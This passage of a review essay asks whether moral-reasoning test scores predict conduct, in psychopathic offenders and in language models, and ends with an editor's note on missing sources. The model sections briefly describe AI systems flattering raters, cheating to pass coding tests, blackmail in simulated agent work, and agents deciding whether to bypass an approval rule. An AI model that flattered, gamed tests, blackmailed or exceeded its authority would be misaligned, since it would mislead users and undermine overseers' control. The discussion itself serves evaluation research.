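| Production tests | .57 | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| Offenders' own reports of reoffending | .32 | 66% | 34% |
| Recognition tests | .16 | 58% | 42% |
| Official records of reoffending | .09 | 54.5% | 45.5% |

The correlation of .57 for production tests is probably too high. It would mean that a half-hour interview about the Heinz dilemma predicts a person's future conduct surprisingly well. The 19 studies are divided among production tests, recognition tests and clinicians' unstructured judgments, so the production figure may depend on only a few of them. If those studies also relied on offenders' own reports of their conduct, that would inflate the correlation further.

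The sizes of the other effects are odd too. The correlation was .21 for male offenders and .32 for female offenders, but .10 for juveniles and .16 for adults. Nearly every offender belongs to one sex and one age group, so the two pairs of figures should have similar averages. They can differ this much only if many studies with weaker results were left out of one of the comparisons, perhaps because they mixed the sexes.

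#### Confessions and police records

The difference between .32 and .09 matters most for deciding what a score measures. An offender's account of his own conduct is verbal, as his test answers are. A man who knows what a good answer to a dilemma sounds like also knows what to say when asked "Have you broken the law since?", and he may say it whether or not it is true. His test answers and his account of his conduct would then agree with each other better than either agrees with what he did.

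Official records have the opposite fault, because the police never hear of most offences. Suppose the true correlation between moral reasoning and reoffending is .32 and self-reports measure reoffending perfectly. Official records would show a correlation of only .09 if their correlation with true reoffending were .28 (.32 × .28 ≈ .09). Such records would be a very poor measure, but they are perhaps possible for minor crimes. The true correlation is probably between .09 and .32.

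#### Raising the scores

If mature moral reasoning prevents crime, teaching it should reduce crime. *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments and quasi-experiments on programmes that try to teach such reasoning. Across 11 studies, the programmes that targeted moral judgment raised it by 0.39 standard deviations. The effect on reoffending was 0.03 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

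The findings do not show that these young people learned only to talk better, because the expected benefit is small even if better reasoning does prevent crime. If the true correlation is .09 and entirely causal, a gain of 0.39 standard deviations in moral judgment should reduce reoffending by about 0.39 × .09 = 0.035 standard deviations. Heynen and colleagues found almost exactly that effect, which is far too small to distinguish from zero.

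With a correlation of .57, the same gain should have reduced reoffending by about 0.22 standard deviations, which would be much easier to detect. So the result counts against the idea that better moral reasoning greatly reduces crime, but it is consistent with a small reduction.

### The treated psychopaths of Oak Ridge

The best-known evidence that moral talk can go with worse conduct comes from Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. Its Social Therapy Unit was a therapeutic community, in which patients treat one another by living and talking together. According to *Barker v. Barker* (Morgan, 2020), a judgment in a lawsuit by former patients, the superintendent hired the psychiatrist Elliott Barker in 1965 to set up the unit. The hospital lacked the resources for ordinary psychotherapy, so the patients were to share decisions and take responsibility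 for their own and one another's health.

#### The study

Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, looked back at 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme. They matched 146 of them with untreated offenders of similar age, criminal history and offence, nearly all of whom had gone to prison. They scored everyone on the PCL-R, classed men with scores of 25 or above as psychopathic, and checked who had reoffended over an average follow-up of more than ten years.

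Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, give the rates:

| Group | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic, treated | 87% | 77% |
| Psychopathic, untreated | 90% | 55% |
| Not psychopathic, treated | 44% | 22% |
| Not psychopathic, untreated | 58% | 39% |

The programme seemed to help the men who were not psychopathic and to make the psychopathic men more violent.

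Larsen reports in *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research* that 46 of the 92 psychopathic men were treated, so the 22-point difference in violence amounts to about ten men. Neither 77% nor 55% of 46 is a whole number, so the groups behind these rates must have been slightly larger or smaller than 46. If we treat the groups as independent, the true difference could plausibly be from 3 to 41 points.

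There is stronger evidence that the results differed between the two kinds of men. Treatment was associated with 22 points more violence in one group and 17 points less in the other, a difference of 39 points with a margin of error of about 23. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference.

#### Did they learn the language of remorse?

Rice and colleagues suggested that both groups had learned the same things, such as social skills and how other people feel. The other men used this knowledge to get on with people, while the psychopathic men used it to "facilitate the manipulation and exploitation of others" (quoted in Larsen).

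The psychopathic patients misbehaved more on the unit but were just as likely as the others to win favourable recommendations from the staff and reach positions of trust, which supports this reading. These men could evidently make an equally good impression despite their behaviour.

Rice and colleagues did not test this explanation. They compared criminal records, and had no measure of what the men had learned to say and no stage scores from before and after the programme. The pattern of crime also doesn't quite fit the explanation. Someone who has become better at manipulating people might commit more fraud or talk his way out of an arrest. But the treated psychopaths reoffended about as often as the untreated ones, only more violently, and it isn't obvious why better social skills would make a man more violent.

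#### What the programme was like

A simpler explanation is that the treatment was brutal. Patients could not refuse it or drop out, and other patients ran most of it with little supervision. Skeem and colleagues describe a room called the Total Encounter Capsule, where groups of naked patients spent up to two weeks at a time and were fed through tubes in the wall. Staff gave psychopathic patients LSD, alcohol and other drugs to break down their glibness and make them anxious and dependent.

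Twenty-eight former patients sued the province and two psychiatrists, Barker and Gary Maier. Larsen cites a 2017 ruling in their favour that compared the treatment to torture. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to trial, where the patients won again. northeastNOW's *Psychiatrists, Ontario government liable for horrific patient abuse* (2020) quotes Morgan's finding that the degradation of patients was "part of the design". In 2022 the appeal court upheld the finding that the doctors and the province had breached their duty to the patients, as Mondaq's *Court of Appeal Summaries* (2022) reports.

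One former patient, whom Larsen describes as psychopathic, told an interviewer that he had left in 1976 hating the staff and unable to control his anger. His account does not suggest that he had learned to sound remorseful. He went on to commit several violent offences.

The programme's cruelty alone can't explain why the non-psychopathic men did better, since both groups went through it. But staff sent psychopathic patients to a disciplinary programme and to seclusion significantly more often, and these punishments predicted reoffending. Skeem and colleagues knew of no analysis that took the punishments into account. Without one, it is hard to say whether the psychopathic men got worse because of what they learned or because of the punishments.

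Another problem is that most of the untreated men in the comparison group had been in prison, so the study compares this hospital with prison as well as treatment with no treatment.

#### Psychopathy from old files

Rice and colleagues scored the PCL-R from hospital files, without interviewing anyone. Files are a good source on arrests, fights and broken parole, but a poorer one on charm or shallow emotion, which the writer may not have noticed. The men over the cut-off may therefore have been selected more for a long and violent record than for the cold, manipulative manner that the explanation depends on.

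This makes it less certain that psychopathy explains the difference in outcomes. The difference itself remains, because raters used the same method for the treated and untreated men.

### Later studies of treatment

Larsen slightly overstates the case in arguing that nobody has replicated the harm found at Oak Ridge and that the study is the only evidence anyone cites for it. In 2000, Robert Hare and colleagues followed 278 men from seven English prisons, some of whom had taken short courses in anger management and social skills. A man's total psychopathy score made no difference to how the courses affected him. But among men who scored high on the interpersonal and emotional traits, 86% of those who took a course were reconvicted within two years, compared with 59% of those who did not.

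Hare and colleagues thought these men might have learned to exploit people better. But they found a similar pattern for the prisons' educational and vocational programmes, which teach skills such as reading or bricklaying. Perhaps prisoners who sign up for courses differ from those who don't, for instance in hoping to impress a parole board. Nobody assigned the men to courses at random, so the study can't rule this out.

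Another Canadian study, Seto and Barbaree (1999), comes closer to the idea of moral performance. It examined how well imprisoned sex offenders behaved in treatment, including their attendance, their participation and the progress their therapists saw. The men who scored higher on psychopathy and also behaved well in treatment were more than five times as likely as the others to commit a serious new offence.

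Later analyses did not support the finding. In 2005, Barbaree reanalysed the same sample with better records, a follow-up of about five years instead of less than three, and a PCL-R cut-off for psychopathy of 25 instead of 15. Serious reoffending hardly differed between psychopathic men who had behaved well in treatment (34%) and those who had behaved badly (30%). A year later, Langton and colleagues enlarged the sample to 418 and found that the psychopathic men who had behaved badly committed new sexual offences sooner and more often, the reverse of the original result.

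A psychopathic man's good behaviour in therapy is not a reliable sign of danger or safety. It may carry little information, much like a high stage score from a very articulate person.

Skeem and colleagues studied 871 patients of ordinary psychiatric services, of whom 72 were psychopathic and another 195 possibly so. Treatment seemed to reduce violence about as much in psychopathic patients as in the others. Like the English study, this was not a randomised trial, and findings from psychiatric patients living in the community may not apply to men like those at Oak Ridge.

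In a Dutch forensic hospital, nurses rated 74 offenders repeatedly over 20 months of cognitive-behavioural treatment. Offenders with high and low psychopathy scores both improved in social behaviour, communication, insight and taking responsibility. But 22% of the high scorers, and none of the low scorers, became more physically aggressive. The study was small, and it doesn't show whether the men who became more aggressive were the ones who had learned to talk about responsibility.

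The later evidence makes it unlikely that treatment generally makes psychopaths more dangerous. Some may still learn what to say without changing how they behave, but hardly any of these studies measured both.

### What would count as conduct in a language model

Tanmay, Han and Chua, Kasat and their colleagues graded models' answers to dilemmas. To learn whether those grades correlate with conduct, researchers would have to observe models doing something other than answering dilemmas, and some observations would be much more informative than others.

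The easiest check is to reword the question. Someone who thinks Heinz may steal the drug should answer yes when asked whether stealing it is acceptable and no when asked whether it is wrong. A model that answers no both times is biased toward the word "no" and may have no settled view about Heinz. Translating the question is a rougher version of the same check, and GPT-4 did poorly on it with the Heinz story. A model that fails is unlikely to have a stable principle behind its answer. Passing is much weaker evidence, because consistent answers don't show how the model would act.

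A stricter check compares a model's stated values with its choices in particular cases, though both are still answers to questions. A model might rate honesty as extremely important and then, a few questions later, advise someone to hide a fault in a car he is selling. Some of the mismatches between reasons and choices in Kasat's study may be of this kind, although the coding makes it hard to be sure. People are inconsistent in similar ways. The French students with psychopathic traits, for example, were more willing to make a sacrifice but no more likely to call it acceptable.

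Only the third kind of evidence, a record of what the model did while working on something else, is conduct in the sense that matters for prisoners. For example, the model might be advising a user who plainly wants to hear that he was right to lie to his wife, or writing a program whose tests it could pass by cheating. Asking the model whether it would flatter or cheat is no substitute, because its answer is a self-report, and Van Vugt and colleagues' figures show how much stronger a link can look when people describe their own behaviour.

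Researchers have one large advantage here over criminologists. The police miss most crimes, but a computer can log every action that a model takes.

#### A study of scores and conduct

A study correlating models' stage scores with their conduct would have to count each model once, because repeated runs of one model are not independent observations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3, researchers would need about 85 models. For a correlation of .5, they would need about 29. With the 13 models in Kasat's study, they would have that chance only if the correlation were about .7 or higher. Models from the same developer also resemble one another, so the numbers actually needed are higher.

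The models would also have to differ in their scores, which Kasat's models hardly did. Adding older and smaller models would spread the scores out, but then the scores would partly measure general ability. A weak model may fail to notice a dishonest shortcut, and so look more honest than a stronger model that takes it. To correct for this, researchers could first give each model the same tasks with permission to use any shortcut, then count only the tasks on which it had found one.

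The tasks should not mention ethics, and honesty should have a downside for the model, such as failing the task. Researchers would also need about 430 tasks per model to tell one that cheats 5% of the time from one that cheats 10% of the time.

Even a strong correlation would not show that good moral reasoning makes a model behave well. A developer who works hard on a model's moral answers probably also trains it not to cheat, so good answers and good conduct would go together even if neither affected the other.

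An experiment could test whether a language model's moral reasoning affects its conduct. Researchers would train one copy of a model on good discussions of moral dilemmas that never mention computer tasks, and a second copy on the same amount of equally well-written text about another subject, such as geology. If the first copy's stage score rose and it also cheated less on computer tasks, its moral reasoning would be affecting its conduct. If only the score rose, the training would have improved what the model says about right and wrong without changing what it does. Heynen and colleagues pooled similar experiments on young offenders, but those experiments couldn't start with identical subjects.

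<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the section: the pages supplied held nothing on language models. The section therefore reports no findings from Oh and Demberg, Cheung and colleagues, the value-action-gap and moral-hypocrisy work, the 2026 Science paper on sycophancy, or Vaid (which is only in the state-of-AI summary). No search was possible for a study correlating a model's stage score with its conduct, so the section does not say whether one exists. These parts of the remit still need sources. The 2006 meta-analysis by Stams and colleagues is unnamed because its pages are marked background only. The d = .03 for reoffending in Heynen and colleagues comes from the researcher's note; the excerpt breaks off before it. -->

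## Whether a high score shows knowledge, articulacy or values

Suppose a man explains well why people should respect one another's property, and robs a shop the same week. He may have known the robbery was wrong and not cared, or he may not have understood his own explanation. A stage test would give him the same score either way, so philosophers who accept the same results about psychopathic offenders can still disagree about what those offenders know.

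### Knowing and not caring

Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths "know what is right or wrong, but simply don't care." In their account, people may judge an act first and then have a feeling about it that helps to hold them back. A psychopathic person would make the judgment without the feeling.

They also suggest that emotion may change how serious an act seems without determining whether people judge it wrong. That would fit the adolescent offenders who sorted wrongs correctly but judged them more leniently.

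The study supports "know" better than "don't care". Cima and colleagues inferred the lack of care from the men's diagnosis, their flat response to stress and their crimes. But the PCL-R counts lack of remorse towards the diagnosis, so a group chosen by it will show little remorse whatever a study finds. The crimes don't set the psychopathic men apart either, since 29% of them had committed murder, compared with 35% of the other offenders, who gave much the same answers to the dilemmas. Nor does committing a crime show a lack of care, because many people know that an act is wrong, care about that, and do it anyway when they are drunk, furious or frightened.

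### Knowing what other people call wrong

In *Psychopaths and blame*, Neil Levy thinks that a high score doesn't show even knowledge of right and wrong. In the 2012 study, offenders had to pick out the half of a list of acts that were wrong regardless of the rules. On his reading, they were predicting what most people would say and no longer giving their own opinions. An anthropologist can do the same in a village whose morality she rejects. She knows how the villagers use the word "wrong", but she doesn't know that the acts are wrong, because she doesn't believe it and knowledge requires belief.

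In philosophy, an amoralist is someone who knows the moral rules but doesn't accept them. An amoralist may use "wrong" to mean only "what other people call wrong". Levy argues that psychopathic offenders could well be like this. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in how well the offenders sorted the acts, as we would expect if they were working out a pattern in how other people use moral words. Offenders with high scores for shallow feeling did worse, perhaps because they had to use their own judgment on acts the pattern didn't cover.

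The link with intelligence is weak evidence, because intelligent people would also sort the acts better if they really understood them. Levy's theory can be tested, since it predicts that psychopathic people will deny that some moral rules bind them at all when they are asked the right questions and have no reason to impress anyone. The survey of online workers described earlier found signs of both ignorance and disagreement, but it did not select participants for being offenders.

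Levy thinks psychopaths know the moral rules but do not understand wrongs that depend on causing distress. In studies Levy cites, they scored lower on concern about harm and fairness but normally, or nearly so, on authority, loyalty and purity. Cardinale and Marsh similarly argue that reasoning from the meanings of words cannot produce a moral response without the right feelings, and that standard dilemmas miss the problem because they test abstract principles.

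Levy adds that psychopaths have trouble with mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in the past and future. If so, they may not understand what is special about harming a person, who remembers a past and has plans that the harm could ruin. Someone could rank "the right to life" first on the DIT without that understanding.

Other philosophers think the fault lies in reasoning. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, meaning roughly their ability to weigh reasons and act on them. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, defends theories that base moral judgment on reason and finds them compatible with the evidence on psychopaths. The PCL-R items on impulsivity and irresponsibility give this view some support, since men with these traits often ruin their own lives as well as other people's. Such a man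 might still argue well about Heinz, because discussing someone else's problem doesn't require him to make a plan and keep to it.

### Does a moral judgment have to move anyone?

Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motive to act on it. Externalists think the motive comes from something else, such as sympathy or a wish to be good, and that a person can make a sincere moral judgment without having any motive to act on it.

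A prisoner might rank principled reasons first on the DIT and yet never have felt any reluctance to rob anyone. An externalist can say that he knows robbery is wrong and that his score reflects moral knowledge. A strict internalist has to say that he doesn't really judge robbery to be wrong, whatever he ticks, so his score reflects something closer to articulacy. More tests would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether a thought that doesn't motivate him at all counts as a moral judgment.

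Levy also concludes that psychopaths lack moral knowledge, but by a different argument. An internalist infers from the prisoner's lack of motivation that he doesn't judge robbery wrong. Levy claims that the prisoner doesn't believe robbery is wrong, in the ordinary sense of "believe", and would admit this if asked in the right way.

Internalism holds that anyone who judges an act wrong has some motive not to do it. That motive can be tiny, so crimes alone can't refute the view. A robber may have been slightly put off by the thought of harming the shopkeeper but wanted the money more.

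Many internalists also add a condition. In the version Eggers describes in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, a person who judges an act wrong has some motive to refrain from it if she is psychologically normal, practically rational or virtuous, depending on the philosopher. The condition allows for illnesses such as depression, in which someone may know that she ought to visit a sick friend and feel no motivation to go. It also allows for psychopathy, because a psychopathic man is not psychologically normal. This kind of internalist can therefore agree with the externalist that he knows robbery is wrong and isn't moved. Eggers thinks philosophers abandoned the unconditional version too soon, because it claims less than its critics suppose.

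Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, thinks that the conditions make internalism too weak to be interesting and that the stronger version is false. The evidence is "acquired sociopathy", in which people seem to keep their moral beliefs after damage to a frontal region of the brain but stop acting on them. An internalist could reply that these patients' moral judgment isn't quite intact. Cima and colleagues mention that patients with damage to the same region are unusually willing to endorse harming one person with their own hands to save several, though they judge most other dilemmas normally.

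Both sides have appealed to what people ordinarily mean by a moral judgment. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund found surprisingly little support among laypeople for the best-known versions of internalism. This weakens one argument for internalism but does not refute the theory, since laypeople could be wrong.

The dispute between internalists and externalists matters less for interpreting a test score than it seems to, because on either view someone still has to look at what the test-taker does. Externalists don't think moral judgment guarantees a motive. Internalists do, but they can infer a motive only from a sincere judgment, and the score doesn't show whether the judgment was sincere.

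### Moral colour-blindness

Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern diagnosis of psychopathy, compared the condition to colour-blindness. Cleckley wrote that one patient, who seemed untouched by tragedy, love or goodness, "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands."

The view that psychopaths are morally blind but can repeat moral language can explain away any result. A psychopathic man's bad answers count as evidence of blindness, and his good ones count as repetition. Colour-blindness, by contrast, can be tested. A colour-blind driver can learn that the top traffic light means stop, and may seem to see red and green, but he will make mistakes when he has to sort loose tiles by colour. If psychopaths are morally blind, there should be a similar test that they fail even when they have learned the right words.

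Sackris argues in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that researchers have looked for a distinct capacity for moral judgment and failed to find one. Blair's 1995 study seemed to have found it using the moral/conventional task, but Blair tested only ten psychopathic men, and just six of them failed to distinguish moral from conventional rules in the usual way. Brain research has not produced consistent results either. A 2022 analysis that pooled 25 imaging studies reproduced none of the findings of an earlier one, although 16 publications appeared in both.

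Sackris suggests that the search for a specifically moral deficit in psychopaths was bound to fail. People seem to use the same general abilities for moral judgments as for other judgments, and the brain seems to have no separate moral faculty that could break down on its own. Weak emotions don't explain such a deficit either, Sackris argues, because people also use their feelings to decide what to eat and wear, so psychopaths should have trouble with those decisions too.

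This goes too far, because a selective problem doesn't require a separate faculty. Some people have a specific difficulty with reading, and nobody supposes that the brain evolved a part for reading. A weak response to other people's distress would be enough to cause a selective problem in psychopathic people, since that response matters a great deal when threatening someone and hardly at all when choosing lunch. In a 1997 study by Blair and colleagues, which Sackris describes, psychopathic men had weaker skin conductance responses than other men to pictures of crying faces, but normal responses to pictures of a snake, a shark and an angry face. The study included only 18 psychopathic men, so it can't prove that their problem is so specific, but it shows that the idea is plausible.

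### What Kohlberg was trying to measure

Kohlberg had a ready answer to anyone who produced a high-scoring villain. Stage tests measure the structure of a person's reasoning, and Kohlberg regarded mature reasoning as necessary for mature moral action but not sufficient. Someone can work out what justice requires and then fail to do it. (Kohlberg was not always so careful. An essay from 1970 endorses Plato's view that whoever knows the good chooses it.)

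Rest later listed four things that moral behaviour needs: noticing that a situation raises a moral issue, judging what would be right, putting that ahead of other aims, and having the persistence to carry it out. The DIT concerns only judging what would be right.

Suppose that a person acts well only when all four go right, and that each goes right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The person would then act well about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and perfect judgment would raise this only to about 51% (0.8³). Someone who puts morality first just 10% of the time would act well only about 6% of the time even with perfect judgment (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8). Scores could therefore be only weakly linked to reoffending even if good judgment helps people behave well.

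The German psychologist Georg Lind tried to separate competence from opinion more thoroughly with the Moral Competence Test, which appeared in the pooled studies under its earlier name, the Moral Judgment Test. People read two stories, one about a doctor and one about two workers facing a dilemma over illegal conduct at work, and rate 12 statements about each. They score well if they rate arguments by their stage, even when the arguments oppose their own view. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* describes the test as measuring a person's morality separately from opinions and beliefs, and applies it to ChatGPT. But a person who is good at judging arguments would score well on it regardless of how they behave.

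Kohlberg's defence means that psychopaths don't count as evidence against the theory, but it also means that nobody can use the score to judge a person's character. Someone who scores 60 on the DIT without having seen the scoring rules can probably tell principled reasons from selfish ones, and puts the principled ones first when asked. This takes some knowledge, at least of which reasons other people respect. The score doesn't show whether the person would notice a moral issue without a prompt, or give it any weight when money was involved.

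Good behaviour may not require a high score. A shy, badly educated nurse may treat patients with great kindness and explain it only by saying that you have to be nice to people. A scorer would put that explanation at about Stage 3.

### From offenders to language models

If high scores can go with bad conduct in people, it seems rash to rely on them for language models. The argument runs like this:

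1. Some people with high stage scores behave badly.
2. A high stage score therefore doesn't guarantee good conduct, even in the species for which psychologists designed the tests.
3. Unless someone shows that the score is a better guide to the conduct of language models, it can't certify a model as safe or good.

The argument requires only a few clear cases of offenders with high scores, and they needn't be psychopathic, so it isn't affected by most of the uncertainty in the pooled studies about psychopathic offenders' average scores. Kantner found 21 men in maximum-security prisons who favoured principled reasons on the DIT. Some may have scored high by chance or changed since their crimes, but it would be remarkable if that explained all 21 scores.

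A few high scorers who behave badly can show that a high score doesn't guarantee good conduct, but they can't show that the score is worthless as evidence. A clean driving licence is a reason to prefer one driver to another, even though some people with clean licences cause terrible crashes. Among offenders, the score is weakly linked to reoffending.

Even if a high score is evidence about a person, it may not be evidence about a language model. A driving examiner can learn a lot about a human learner in 40 minutes because the examiner can assume that the learner knows what a pedestrian is and doesn't want to die. A driverless car might pass the same test and then fail to recognise a man carrying a ladder. Stage tests also depend on many assumptions about whoever takes them. Someone who reasons at Stage 5 has usually spent years living with other people, keeping promises and getting into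 trouble for breaking them. Any link between scores and conduct in people may depend on that history, which a language model doesn't have.

#### Where the comparison fails

Researchers already know that a high-scoring psychopath has hurt people, because his record contributed to his diagnosis. A model that has only taken a stage test has no such record, so we don't yet know whether it behaves badly. Calling it a psychopath assumes bad conduct that someone would need to show.

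The diagnosis "know but don't care" doesn't carry over to language models either. Psychopathic offenders have unusually weak feelings for other people, and the phrase contrasts them with people who do care. Nobody knows whether a language model has feelings, or what caring would mean for one. A model might behave well without feelings, or behave badly for reasons unrelated to coldness, such as misreading an instruction.

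An offender may also want to impress the person testing him, but researchers can reduce that motive, for example by promising anonymity. Post-training has led language models to give answers that appeal to raters rather than true ones, as *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes, and telling a model that its answers are anonymous won't undo the effect of that training.

Models may also have been trained on the test, or on something very like it. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly changed the wording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The changes significantly reduced the match between models' ratings and people's, though the size of the drop varied by model. The earlier match may therefore have depended partly on familiar wording. GPT-4's good scores on new DIT stories are consistent with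 this, since a model can often find a respectable reason in a story that it has slightly misjudged.

A model's score may also depend on the character it is playing. A model that answers as a thoughtful adviser can answer as a swindler a minute later if the user asks. People can play parts too, as the delinquents did when they answered as policemen, but they go back to being themselves when they stop. With a model, the developer decides which character appears by default. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, describes how those texts prescribe a character for Claude. Claude may disagree open-mindedly and refuse harmful requests, but some other kinds of disagreement count as misalignment.

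A stage test usually samples only that default character. It would be more useful to repeat the test after long conversations and under several sets of instructions, and to report the lowest score as well as the average. Conduct can also depend on small cues about who the model is supposed to be. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* cites work by Lynch and colleagues on simulated blackmail. In that work, calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name changed its behaviour more than removing the conflict between its goals did.

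#### When talk is part of the act

There is good reason to be less suspicious of words when they come from a language model. What a man says about property doesn't stop him from stealing a wallet, but a model acts by producing text, including the commands that send an email or move money, and each piece of text depends on what came before it. Suppose a model working in sales writes "this customer has said she can't afford the upgrade" before it decides what to do. That sentence then helps determine what it does next. If training has made the model write such sentences whenever they are relevant, and act on them, then its way of talking helps guide its conduct and would be part of its values as defined here.

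This could be true of some models and not others, and a good essay about Heinz doesn't show that it is. The model has to raise the moral consideration unprompted during the sales task, and the consideration has to affect its decision. Researchers could test for that effect by deleting the sentence about the customer, or replacing it with an equally long one about the weather, and seeing whether the model still declines to sell. If it does, the sentence probably didn't affect the decision, though the same consideration might have done so through the model's internal calculations. Those are harder to check. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), current methods can trace some causes inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important facts.

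### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed in *Nature* in 2026 that researchers stop treating good moral answers as proof of moral ability. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from its use on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can make grammatical mistakes and still know the grammar. Haas and colleagues worry about the reverse, a model that usually gives appropriate moral answers but may lack moral competence.

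Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that the proposal calls for questions that weren't in models' training data and that a model guessing what people want to hear will get wrong. He said researchers also need to ask the same question in different formats, because models have given opposite answers when a question changed from multiple choice to a short open reply.

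The most useful part of the proposal is changing one detail at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, for example, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model should change its answer when the party is added, but not when the lie is moved from a Monday to a Tuesday. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a similar method that psychologists already use with people, with four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of one dilemma, a hospital director could stop a virus with a drug that will kill a student with a weak immune system. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two versions, the director could save the student by taking her out of quarantine, at the risk of spreading one virus or the other.

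Suppose someone approves of giving the drug in 40% of such cases when the benefit is large and 20% when it is small, and of the rescue in 80% and 60% respectively. Approval is 20 points higher when the benefit is large, so sensitivity to consequences is 0.20. Approval is 40 points higher when a moral norm demands the act than when one forbids it. Under the model's assumptions, norms matter only in the 80% of cases that consequences haven't decided, so sensitivity to norms is 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.50.

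Nobody could tell these influences apart with only the first version. People high in psychopathy are often more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, which could mean that they care more about the several or that they mind harming the one less. The second is much more likely, given everything else known about psychopathy, but either would lead them to answer yes to the trolley problem.

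#### Testing the reasons

Other proposals concentrate on reasoning. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose that evaluations assess whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent instead of checking its verdicts against people's. Kilov and Hendy divide the task into five parts: finding the morally relevant features, weighing them, stating the reasons those features provide, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. Stage tests give no credit for saying that more information is needed.

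*Position* (2026), a paper on evaluations of moral reasoning in AI, criticizes researchers for using tests of a model's values in place of tests of whether it can handle moral norms. It also cites a finding by Snoswell and colleagues that evaluations of a model's justifications do not test whether the reasoning supports the decision. The coding of Kasat's mismatches did not test this either.

*Measuring AI Accountability* recommends cross-examination. Each common type of argument has standard weak points that a tester can challenge. If a model argues that reporting a colleague will cause harm, for instance, the tester can ask how likely the harm is and whether keeping quiet would cause more. A model that has only copied the form of an argument should fail to answer well, but it may succeed because it has read a great many arguments along with the replies to them. Barristers also defend positions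 they don't hold under much tougher questioning. Good answers under cross-examination are better evidence of knowledge than a single good paragraph, but hardly better evidence of values.

"Competence" also has several meanings here. Kilov and Hendy define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, although the five parts of their test all concern judgment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions a stronger sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and says current models lack it. Haas and colleagues set an intermediate standard by asking for answers that respond to the right reasons. A psychopathic offender who understands other people's morality well might pass a written test of that kind. A model that passed would therefore have shown knowledge, but researchers would still have to find out how it used that knowledge.

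#### Coherence in what a model does

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, comes closer to testing conduct. It places nine leading models in three simulated jobs, each with a decision that the model can carry out or leave to a human. In the first, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter the code that will stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In the second, the agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused it because of the cost. In the third, the agent must decide whether to tell a customer directly about a financial company's data policy or just send a link.

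Libert and colleagues did not say which choice was right. They measured whether the choices hung together, using four conditions:

- Rewording the situation should make no difference.
- Raising the stakes should push the choice in one direction or not at all, without going back and forth.
- The model should not act half the time and hold back the other half in the same situation.
- When everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities allow it, the model should choose it.

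They wrote each situation in five wordings at five levels of seriousness, and ran the main version of each 100 times. To measure the effect of rewording, they calculated how much the rate at which a model acted varied across the five wordings, then subtracted the variance expected from chance. For example, if a model acted 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, the variance would be 0.10. Chance accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.0025 of that. The remaining 0.0975 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points from wording alone.

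No model met the conditions across all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always or the reverse. Doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another, so a model's good behaviour may not carry over even between jobs, whereas a person's stage score is supposed to carry over from the Heinz dilemma to the Singh dilemma.

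Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values or intentions, cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. Three jobs are too few to support that conclusion. They also chose situations in which both options were defensible, so a small nudge may have been enough to reverse a model's choice. The study also had no human baseline, and people's decisions can depend on wording too. Still, 99 points is hard to reconcile with a settled disposition about leaks or pensioners, however well the model writes about either.

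Coherence also does not make an agent good, as Libert and colleagues recognise when they call it a floor. An agent that sold the more expensive plan to every confused pensioner, whatever the price or wording, would fully meet the first three conditions. It would fail the fourth only if the company had made clear that nobody should sell to vulnerable customers.
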